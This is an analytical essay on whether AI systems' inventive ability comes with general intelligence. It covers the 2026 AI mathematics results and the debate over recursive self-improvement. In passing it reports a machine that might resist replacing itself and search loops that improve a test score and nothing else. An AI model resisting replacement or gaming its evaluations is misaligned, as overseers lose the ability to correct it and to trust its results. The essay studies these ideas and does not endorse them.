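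AlphaEvolve supports a narrower conclusion, that extra trials can replace much of the intelligence needed once somebody has supplied a reliable evaluator that takes little compute. Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Their judgement is based on 2025 models, and stronger models may make better proposals. Those models would still need a way to tell which proposals work, and people supplied the starting problem in all of the AlphaEvolve experiments.

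## AI research agents: does general ability bring discovery?

AlphaEvolve could work on a problem only after somebody had written an evaluator for it. General-purpose language models have less need for custom evaluators in mathematics, because one proof checker can judge their work on many different problems. If inventive ability comes with general intelligence, these models should start to make discoveries as they get better at everything else. In 2026 they did so in mathematics, sometimes on problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Evidence from other fields is much scarcer and less favourable.

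### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

AI companies tend to announce what their models have solved but not how often they failed, so nobody can work out a success rate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set a fixed test and reported every failure. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed. In August 2026 he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, choosing those that seemed most difficult and interesting. A person who settled any of them could have expected to publish in a high-level journal.

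The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access or human help, only some software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none.

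The research organisation Epoch AI, where Adamczewski works, also made less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. The table includes these and the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
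| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's two successes, against none for the other four models, could be luck. If all five models were equally able, both successes would still go to Astra about one time in 25. The repeated attempts make luck much less likely. Not counting the original run, Astra solved problem 74 in five out of five attempts and problem 126 in three out of three, always for less than $300. The other four models had each failed at both. Astra, the newest OpenAI model, could evidently solve problems that the others could not solve at that price.

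The table also suggests that extra attempts can only partly replace ability. Astra solved two problems every time and three others occasionally, but it failed all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems. If it had the same 3 per cent chance on every problem at every attempt, it would almost never solve one problem six times in a row. The five solutions cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each.

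The test probably understates what the models can do in mathematics, because they had to both find each proof and write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from earlier in the year. An OpenAI model had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

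Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, which left 63 open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by that model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9 per cent, but this is only a rough guide because some results are partial and OpenAI chose which to publish.

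The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. If so, people usually supplied only the question, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't check how much guidance they contained.

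Some of the proofs were wrong. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It revised 14 more. This is a small share of the 722 papers, but it includes only the errors OpenAI found in its first day of corrections. A company representative said about half the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

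The results with Lean proofs are much more likely to be correct. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was fairly sure the proof was correct, though he thought almost nobody yet understood any of the new proofs. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She complained that the manuscript cited earlier work without discussing why that work mattered.

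Lean checks that a conclusion follows, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs.

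### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it would tell mathematicians how closely they can estimate the number of primes below any given size. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. A day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof after running several independent checking programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their declaration.

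Alpöge contributed more than the people who posed problems to OpenAI's model. He worked with Claude for about six weeks and directed the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. He doesn't yet understand all of the proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Two earlier Claude models had scored zero on the Erdős problems. A low score on a fixed budget without guidance is therefore weak evidence of what a model of the same family may achieve a few months later, with an expert directing it and far more computing. It also means we can't credit the Riemann proof to the model's ability alone.

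On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of another conjecture, from 1979, about which mathematical expressions are hard to compute. Anthropic's proof had passed three independent checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Models from both companies solved the problem, which suggests that the ability is not unique to one of them.

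### How much the proofs owe to people

A model can appear to have discovered a result that it only found in the published literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. Experts made a milder criticism of the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, telling Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones drew on ideas in recent papers without citing them properly.

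Even a correct and new proof may owe most of its ideas to other people. In October OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no obvious obstacle in it. He told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He expects the harder half of the problem to take much longer, because there is no comparable work to build on.

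The proofs can still count as discoveries despite this dependence, just as the Wright brothers count as inventors despite theirs. But it suggests that the models' best inventive work so far has been to carry existing lines of thought further than people had the time or patience to.

Problem 1 on Bloom's list seems to need something more. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. With n numbers, the powers of two go up to half of 2ⁿ, while the best construction known before Astra went up to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős believed from 1931 that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by constructing grids of numbers from which one can build sets whose largest number is an ever smaller fraction of 2ⁿ. While working through the proof, Bloom found that he could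 express it more naturally in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points.

Nobody can yet say how original such arguments are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. On a first look, Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 amounted to three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also amounted to three. This is some evidence that Astra was not just recalling a single trick.

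### Research without a proof checker

Mathematics suits these models because a computer can check whether they have succeeded. In most research, people have to judge whether an experiment answers an interesting question and whether its results mean what they seem to.

AI research is a convenient test case because an agent can do all of it on a computer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two pieces of unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and people who have already worked on a question may be hard to please. Still, doing the engineering was evidently not enough to produce research that specialists would accept.

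Credit is also harder to assign outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude started with much of the problem already solved, and its success is weak evidence that it could have found the system from public knowledge.

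The best comparison of human and AI ideas uses much older models. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked a language model and specialists in language processing to propose research projects. Other specialists rated the model's ideas as more novel, without knowing which were which. In a follow-up the next year, Si and his colleagues randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing it up. When reviewers rated the finished work, scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI ideas lost their lead.

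An idea can therefore sound original but have flaws that appear only when somebody tries it. Tests of divergent thinking, such as the unusual-uses task, can also miss such flaws. The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may choose better, but the method is still good because it evaluates ideas by their results.

### Research taste

The missing skill in such cases may be research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments and to judge what the results show. The Erdős test does not measure it, because Bloom chose the problems and Erdős had already posed or popularised them, often with cash prizes to indicate how hard he thought they were. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work finding the right statements is often much harder than proving them.

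The models must have some taste within a problem, because a long proof needs intermediate results, called lemmas, and the prover has to choose which ones to attempt. The prover soon finds out whether a lemma helps to complete the proof. It may take ten years to find out whether a research topic was a good choice, so a model has far less opportunity to learn from its mistakes in choosing topics.

Asking people to predict results can measure part of research taste. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and asked which had worked better. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A language model given extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and able to search the literature, was right 64 per cent of the time. Across all fields its accuracy was 77 per cent, but strong general models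 without the extra training did no better than chance.

This result counts against the view that taste comes automatically with general ability, since those general models were far better than the average person at mathematics and programming. It counts equally against the view that only people can have taste, because a few thousand examples were enough to train it in a model. But the task covers only part of a researcher's taste. Someone could predict perfectly which of two methods will score higher without noticing that neither is worth developing.

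Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that people will have to keep directing AI research because a model can't guess everything they want. He treats a project as a series of decisions. In one version of his model, the human effort needed per decision is

ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

where ν is the share of decisions in which the AI cannot predict what people intend, and v, between 0 and 1, is how far a computer can check the work. If ν is 0.8, automatic checking cuts the effort from 0.87 to 0.18. It doesn't cut it to zero, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell the AI what people wanted instead. The numbers come from Liang's assumptions rather than from measurements.

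Liang concludes that AI will speed up the use of existing knowledge but not research at the frontier. OpenAI's manuscripts count against this in mathematics, since one prompt was apparently enough for most of them. Liang's model can accommodate them because it defines "novel" as hard to infer from what people want, not as new to the world. An instruction to prove a particular conjecture states the goal completely, even if every step of the proof is new. Liang's argument is stronger for research in which people discover what they want to know as they go.

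### Whether AI test scores share a general factor

If one general ability lies behind all of a model's scores, we might expect models with more of it to do better research. Researchers have looked for such an ability with the methods Spearman used on schoolchildren. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 language models on a public set of tests and found that a single factor accounted for about 85 per cent of the variance, roughly twice what g explains in people. The factor's correlation with model size was 0.49.

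The comparison with people is misleading in some ways. Many of the models on such lists are modified copies of the same few originals, so they resemble a few large families more than 1,232 unrelated schoolchildren. Models also differ enormously in how much computing went into training them, and more training improves nearly every score. Suppose that scores on two tests each depend on training and on a skill specific to that test, that the two skills are unrelated, and that training contributes nine times as much variance as either skill. The scores will correlate at 0.9 even though the tests measure separate skills. Using fewer models and more varied tasks, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the same year, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

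Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to any such single scale because equally sensible ways of weighting tasks would rank the same systems differently. How serious this objection is depends on how closely the scores correlate. Suppose that ten tests all correlate with one another at r, and that one researcher ranks models by the average of five of them and another by the average of the other five. The two averages will correlate at

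5r / (1 + 4r)

If r is 0.8, this is 0.95, and the choice of tests hardly matters. If r is 0.2, it is 0.56, and the two researchers will often disagree about which model is more intelligent. Ilić's results suggest that r is closer to 0.8 for language models on written tests. But written tests leave out most of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind, such as seeing, grasping objects and responding to emotion. A factor found among tests of one kind can't show that their objection is wrong for intelligence as a whole.

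Too few models have made discoveries to include discovery in such an analysis. The Erdős results fit the idea that research success follows general ability, since the only model to solve anything was OpenAI's newest and strongest. They also fit the narrower idea that it follows mathematical ability, which companies have trained very heavily. At least in mathematics, ordinary tests can no longer help decide between these ideas, because when every model gets full marks, the scores can't predict which one will discover something. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI turned to open problems because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests.

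Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks great general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one type of task doesn't show that it can do others. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no reason to expect that Claude can plan a good biology experiment, and the rejected AI research is no reason to think less of the mathematics.

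### Deutsch on prediction and explanation

The physicist David Deutsch argues that discovery differs in kind from prediction. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but gives no reasons. If we described a spaceship to it, it could tell us whether the ship would explode on take-off, but it could not design the ship or tell us how to prevent the explosion. For that, we would need an explanation of why ships explode.

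Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people arrive at explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extrapolating from observations. He says a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter mourns her daughter would work as well with a different god and a different grief, whereas the tilt of the Earth's axis accounts for the seasons only if it has a particular size and direction. On this view, training a machine to predict the next word or the next result will not enable it to explain anything new, however accurate its predictions become.

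Deutsch's oracle is more useful for invention than his example suggests. Someone who could consult it easily might submit a million spaceship designs and build one that it predicted would work. The satellite antenna was designed this way, with the simulator as the oracle. But Deutsch is partly right, because the method works only if the search can reach a good design within the number of queries available, and engineers usually rely on explanations to decide where to look.

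His argument also supposes that a system trained by prediction can only predict. Companies now train their models further by rewarding correct solutions, and a model that proposes lemmas, has a program check them and discards the failures is doing something quite like guessing and criticising. It is harder to tell whether its guesses amount to explanations, since a proof can establish that a statement is true without making clear why. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who said that the result of one of OpenAI's October proofs had made his own work easier but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. In the same article, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built, and says that the purpose of mathematics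 was never only to prove results.

Few people understand a difficult human proof in its first month, so the fact that people don't understand an AI's proof is not evidence that it contains no explanation. Bloom explained several of Astra's arguments in a paragraph or two. Root.cz reports that many of OpenAI's late November results come from a common framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions). If mathematicians confirm this and start to use the framework for their own problems, that would be much better evidence against Deutsch than any number of separate proofs, because one would expect an explanation to be generally useful.

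### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on nothing written after 1911 to test whether it would arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Because the model could not have read the answer, success would show that a system trained largely by prediction can produce a deep new explanation.

The result would be convincing only if the experimenters gave the model no hints. A prompt that asked whether gravity might be a matter of geometry would supply the hardest step. The experimenters would also have to count the failures, because a model that wrote ten thousand theories might produce the right one by luck, and people who already know the answer could easily pick it out.

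A failure would be weaker evidence than a success. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so it would not show that the model lacked general intelligence. The model might also have had too little training text. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models only on old texts, with cut-offs from 1913 onwards, so that historians can question them about the period. The texts contain about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with many trillions for a leading modern model. Each model has 4 billion parameters, half as many as the small one that struggled to format its code in *X-evolve*. If such a model failed to find relativity, that would be almost no evidence for or against Deutsch's argument.

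Modern models can take a version of the test on open problems, because everything they have read predates the discovery. Epoch AI notes that the models it had evaluated by late October had published knowledge cut-offs of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. Astra therefore passed a test of this kind five times. But each time it had a precise question that mathematicians already considered important, and a program that could check the answer. Einstein began with a puzzle of his own, about why a falling person would not feel his weight, and had to work out what a satisfactory answer would be. A closer equivalent today would give a model the unsolved difficulties of a whole field and let it choose which to work on.

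## What the self-improvement argument assumes about inventive ability

An AI model that could choose and solve open problems in AI research would make discoveries that improved the next model. If the next model were also a better researcher, it would improve its successor further. This process is called recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good's argument for it assumes that a machine with enough general intelligence would also be good at inventing machines.

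### Good's argument step by step

Good worked towards the argument for more than a decade. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that a machine would probably overtake people intellectually once it could do its own programming. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this might happen. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed the date would be 1978.

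The 1965 argument leaves out the lizard and the baby. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
5. If people design the first one, it can design a better machine than itself, which can design a better one still, and so on.
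6. Machines will therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The second premise, which makes machine design part of general intelligence, is hard to dispute, and step 3 follows because the definition covers "all" intellectual activities. The difficulty is in step 4. Good's argument doesn't cover a machine that far surpasses everyone at 99 out of 100 intellectual activities but is a mediocre engineer. Such a machine is unlikely if inventive ability nearly always comes with the other 99 abilities, but otherwise people might build extremely capable machines for decades without starting an intelligence explosion.

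Good had considered a similar possibility in 1962, that machines might have only a little intelligence but an immense memory. They would translate, write music and help scientists find information, all at great speed, but gifted people would find most of their work uninspired. Good thought machines would probably not be limited in this way.

Step 5 also leaves out how much better each machine is than its designer. A long series of better machines leads to an explosion only if the improvements don't become too small.

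### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the missing assumption explicit. His *proportionality thesis* is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people with an intelligence of 100 can build a machine with 110, a machine with 110 can build one with 121, and so on. At 10 per cent per generation, the 49th machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

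These figures can't be IQs, which only compare people with one another. Chalmers acknowledges that if the thesis holds on one scale, it will fail on a logarithmic version of that scale, where the same machines improve by equal steps and thus by shrinking percentages. He therefore limits the argument to scales that roughly match our intuitive judgements of intelligence.

Chalmers says the thesis might fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if the gains diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop near an upper limit. To defend proportionate or even growing gains, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

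The example makes individual ability look more important than it was. Several groups in Germany, Britain and the United States built computers in the 1930s and 1940s. Like the makers of aeroplanes, they depended on a large body of earlier work. Without Turing, the world would still have had computers, perhaps a little later. His contribution to the designs of his time is a better measure of his design ability than the whole computer, but it is much harder to estimate.

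A machine might also be able to design a successor but not do so, so the lack of a successor would not necessarily show that the machine lacked inventive ability. Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and suggested allowing it to improve itself instead. Chalmers thinks that if the explosion does not happen, the most likely reason will be a lack of motivation or active prevention by people.

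### When gains add up and when they fade

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a nuclear reactor to show why the size of the gains matters. In a reactor, each neutron produces an average of k new neutrons by splitting atoms. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. For self-improvement, the corresponding question is how large a further gain each gain makes possible.

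The table shows what happens if the first redesign of an AI system raises its design ability by 10 per cent. Ability starts at 1.

| Size of later gains | First three gains | Ability after ten redesigns | Ability in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gain before | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 | Never passes about 1.21 |
| Nine-tenths of the gain before | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 1.9 | Never passes about 2.7 |
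| 10% divided by the number of the redesign | 10%, 5%, 3.3% | 1.3 | No limit |
| The same each time | 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 | No limit |
| One-tenth larger each time | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | 4.4 | No limit |

Ten successive gains of 10% multiply ability by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, even infinitely many redesigns raise ability by only about a fifth. In both cases every machine designs a better machine than itself, as Good said it would.

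Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points out that diminishing gains can add up without limit. He was replying to fellow computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had argued that a system could improve itself infinitely often and still be bounded. Yampolskiy's counterexample is the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without end although its terms shrink towards zero. The third row of the table uses the same pattern, so ability has no limit, but it takes about 620 redesigns to double. At one redesign a month, doubling would take more than fifty years, which is too slow to be called an explosion.

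Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the forecast of an intelligence explosion relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't make them plausible. Computer chips are a well-known example of the problem. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

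Chips nevertheless kept improving, because the industry hired the extra researchers. A self-improving AI would supply its own, since the same computers can run more copies of a more efficient program. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the rate of research. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024 and got some values above 1 and some below. So even if ideas get harder to find, an explosion remains possible if they get harder slowly enough.

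### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention it. He starts with any capacity G that *amplifies itself*. Let G(x) be how much of this capacity system x has, and G′(x) the highest level of it in any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying if

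- people can create a system with more G than they have, so G′(people) > G(people)
- in the systems that follow, G′ rises at least in proportion to G.

He uses programming ability as his example. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and better programmers can write proportionately better programs, then programming ability will explode unless something prevents it.

Chalmers uses H for any other capacity we care about, such as doing science or making peace. For H to explode along with G, any given level of H need only be reachable with enough G. He also allows a weaker condition, that G goes along with the capacity to *create* systems that have H. In his example, good designers may be no happier than other people, but they may be better at creating happy systems.

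This last step makes Chalmers's argument much harder to refute. Engineers already build machines with abilities the engineers themselves lack, such as chess programs that easily beat their programmers. An AI designer that couldn't plan a biology experiment might build a system that could. So uneven abilities in the first machine would not show that the effects of self-improvement must be limited to what that machine does well.

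*The singularity overview and framework* (2012) concludes that the dispute over g is irrelevant, since the argument needs only some self-amplifying capacity that correlates with others of practical importance. This is right about g, because Thomson's demonstration that many small abilities can produce positive correlations does not undermine Chalmers's second version.

G is inventive ability applied to AI, so we still have to ask whether it is a single ability. Calling it G gives us no reason to believe that it is. Early improvements might come from faster code, later ones from better chips, and still later ones from a new theory of learning. If these require different skills, a system could become twice as good at writing fast code and no better at developing theories, and the loop would stop when it needed a new theory. The premise could also become circular, like the claim that the general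 won because he was intelligent. If "AI design ability" means whatever lets a system build its successor, we can't use it to predict that the successor will build another unless we measure that ability separately.

### Chimpanzees, people and returns on cognition

Yudkowsky's best-known reason for expecting one general capacity is a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has much the same parts. Natural selection shaped both brains for tasks such as finding food, raising young and dealing with rivals. It never selected for skill at rocket design, but people have landed on the Moon. Whatever made our ancestors better at those tasks evidently also made them much better at a vast number of new ones, as we would expect if they had more of a general ability.

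The comparison supports the idea that a small change in the brain can have a large effect on invention. This is compatible with the modest effects of IQ in the Finnish data, because an ability that nearly all people share doesn't explain differences between them.

Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence has not become steadily harder to improve. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is a great oversimplification. Our ancestry may also make such improvements look easier than they usually are, because any species that can discuss the subject must descend from animals whose brains kept improving.

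Yudkowsky's other argument concerns what he calls *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. When people invented farming, science and computers, they used the results to invent more things, but they couldn't enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could use its gains to add processors or rewrite its own algorithms. He therefore expects it to progress much faster than humans have. The difference is real, but its importance depends on how much better a system becomes at research when its hardware doubles. At the pessimistic extreme he describes, ability grows only with the logarithm of effort, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would.

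### Hanson's objection: many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson has debated this with Yudkowsky since 2008. He accepts that machines may eventually do most mental tasks better than people and that the economy may then grow much faster. He rejects the idea of a *local* explosion, in which one small team finds a powerful new AI design and, within days or months, its system becomes better at innovation than everyone else in the world combined.

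Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage in which Hanson gives 15 reasons against such an explosion. Several of them concern the nature of inventive ability:

- Most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.
- Intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work.
- Brains resemble cities and economies, in which a mass of good details matters more than the overall plan.
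- Many separate mental modules contribute to each task, which would explain why people's test scores share a common factor.
- People outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture, so a small difference in brains could have been enough.

The last point is a reply to the comparison with chimpanzees. If brains only had to pass a threshold at which people could learn reliably from one another, the Moon landing resulted from thousands of generations of shared knowledge. Henrich's starving explorers fit this explanation. But Derex and Boyd's totem-pole game suggests both sides are partly right, because people gained far more from sharing discoveries than random programs did.

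The Wrights relied on the work of earlier inventors, which supports Hanson's point about geniuses. His claim that intelligence isn't especially productive in research fits the Finnish data less well, since a high score made about twice as much difference to the number of inventors as to the number of doctors. But Hanson denies only that intelligence is vastly more productive in research than in other work.

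One of Hanson's reasons is less convincing now than in 2016. He wrote that in 60 years of AI research the overall architecture of a system had made only a modest difference. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design that most language models have since used. Even so, much of the later progress came from more data and computing, and hundreds of laboratories soon used the transformer, so it did not give one small team a lasting advantage over the rest of the world.

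A reader of the passage complained that some of Hanson's sources don't support his claims as strongly as his wording implies, and Muehlhauser agreed. The 15 claims on the list are better treated as hypotheses than as established facts.

### Chollet, Vinding and the meaning of "intelligence"

Chollet makes a more radical objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that all intelligence is specialised for a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not learn to control eight arms, and might die within days. A brain also needs an upbringing, a language and a civilisation before it can invent anything. In his view, most of our problem-solving ability is outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, so improving one brain or program would soon have little effect because the rest of the system would hold it back.

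As evidence, Chollet notes that most people with very high IQs never solve a famous problem, and he mentions the policemen and clerks in Terman's study. The study is weaker support than Chollet suggests, because nothing indicates that these men were trying to discover anything. The comparison also covers only the narrow range of human ability, so it can't show what would happen with a mind as different from ours as ours is from a chimpanzee's.

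In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky accepted that minds need surroundings to learn from but denied that this makes the mind unimportant. A chimpanzee that grows up among people, with their books and tools, doesn't become an engineer. He also argued that no mind could do well in every conceivable environment, but that the real world has regularities a good general learner can use in many situations. For example, human brains adapted to the savannah can work out how to travel through space.

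Go shows that inherited knowledge isn't always necessary. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. After three days it won all 100 games against an earlier version, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But the program had the exact rules and a perfect measure of success, since every game ends in a win or a loss. Chollet's argument is stronger for inventions that somebody must test in the world.

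In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks that much of the disagreement comes from using "intelligence" in two senses. It may mean cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, or it may mean the ability to achieve goals. A brilliant head without a body would have great cognitive abilities but would be helpless against a lion. People achieve their goals with hands, speech, machines and other people as well as with brains. So a machine with far greater cognitive abilities than ours would not necessarily be able to achieve far more, because that would also depend on what tools it had.

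Both senses occur in the self-improvement argument. The machine in Good's first premise surpasses people at intellectual activities, which are cognitive. To produce a better machine, though, it may need factories, electricity and the cooperation of thousands of suppliers. Vinding compares intelligence to a country's gross domestic product, a useful single number that summarises many separate activities. We don't expect a country's output to explode when it reaches a certain level, and he sees no more reason to expect intelligence to do so.

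Vinding's main example, taken from the software engineer Ramez Naam, is Intel, whose engineers design chips with the help of computers that contain its earlier chips. The company is thus a self-improving system with abilities far beyond any one person's, yet its growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding adds that a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

Intel is an imperfect comparison because it can't benefit from a new design until a factory has produced it. An AI system could use a better algorithm the same day, on the computers it already has. Vinding's argument therefore works best against an explosion that needs new hardware at every step, and is much weaker against a burst of software improvements, which might continue for a long time before hardware became the limit.

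### What follows if the abilities come apart

A narrow system could start the self-improvement loop if inventive ability in AI doesn't require general intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expects developers to automate AI research one task at a time, with separate programs that write code, search for designs or test the results. Together these programs could improve AI faster and faster, even if none of them had general intelligence or redesigned itself. AlphaEvolve took a small step of this kind when it cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

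Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, similarly argued in 2021 that something narrower than artificial general intelligence would be enough to transform the world. He proposed the term PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that can do everything people now do to speed up science and technology. PASTA doesn't have to tell jokes or raise children, but it is broader than a program for designing AI because it has to cover experiments in every science.

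AI is a promising field for a narrow inventor, because a computer can score many improvements automatically. Search programs are good at pursuing goals such as a faster program or a higher test score, but they may improve the score and nothing else. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most self-improvement loops built on language models level off quickly, some after only a few rounds. Even the most sophisticated loops depend on tests that people wrote. A model that judges its own work without outside feedback often makes its answers worse when it revises them.

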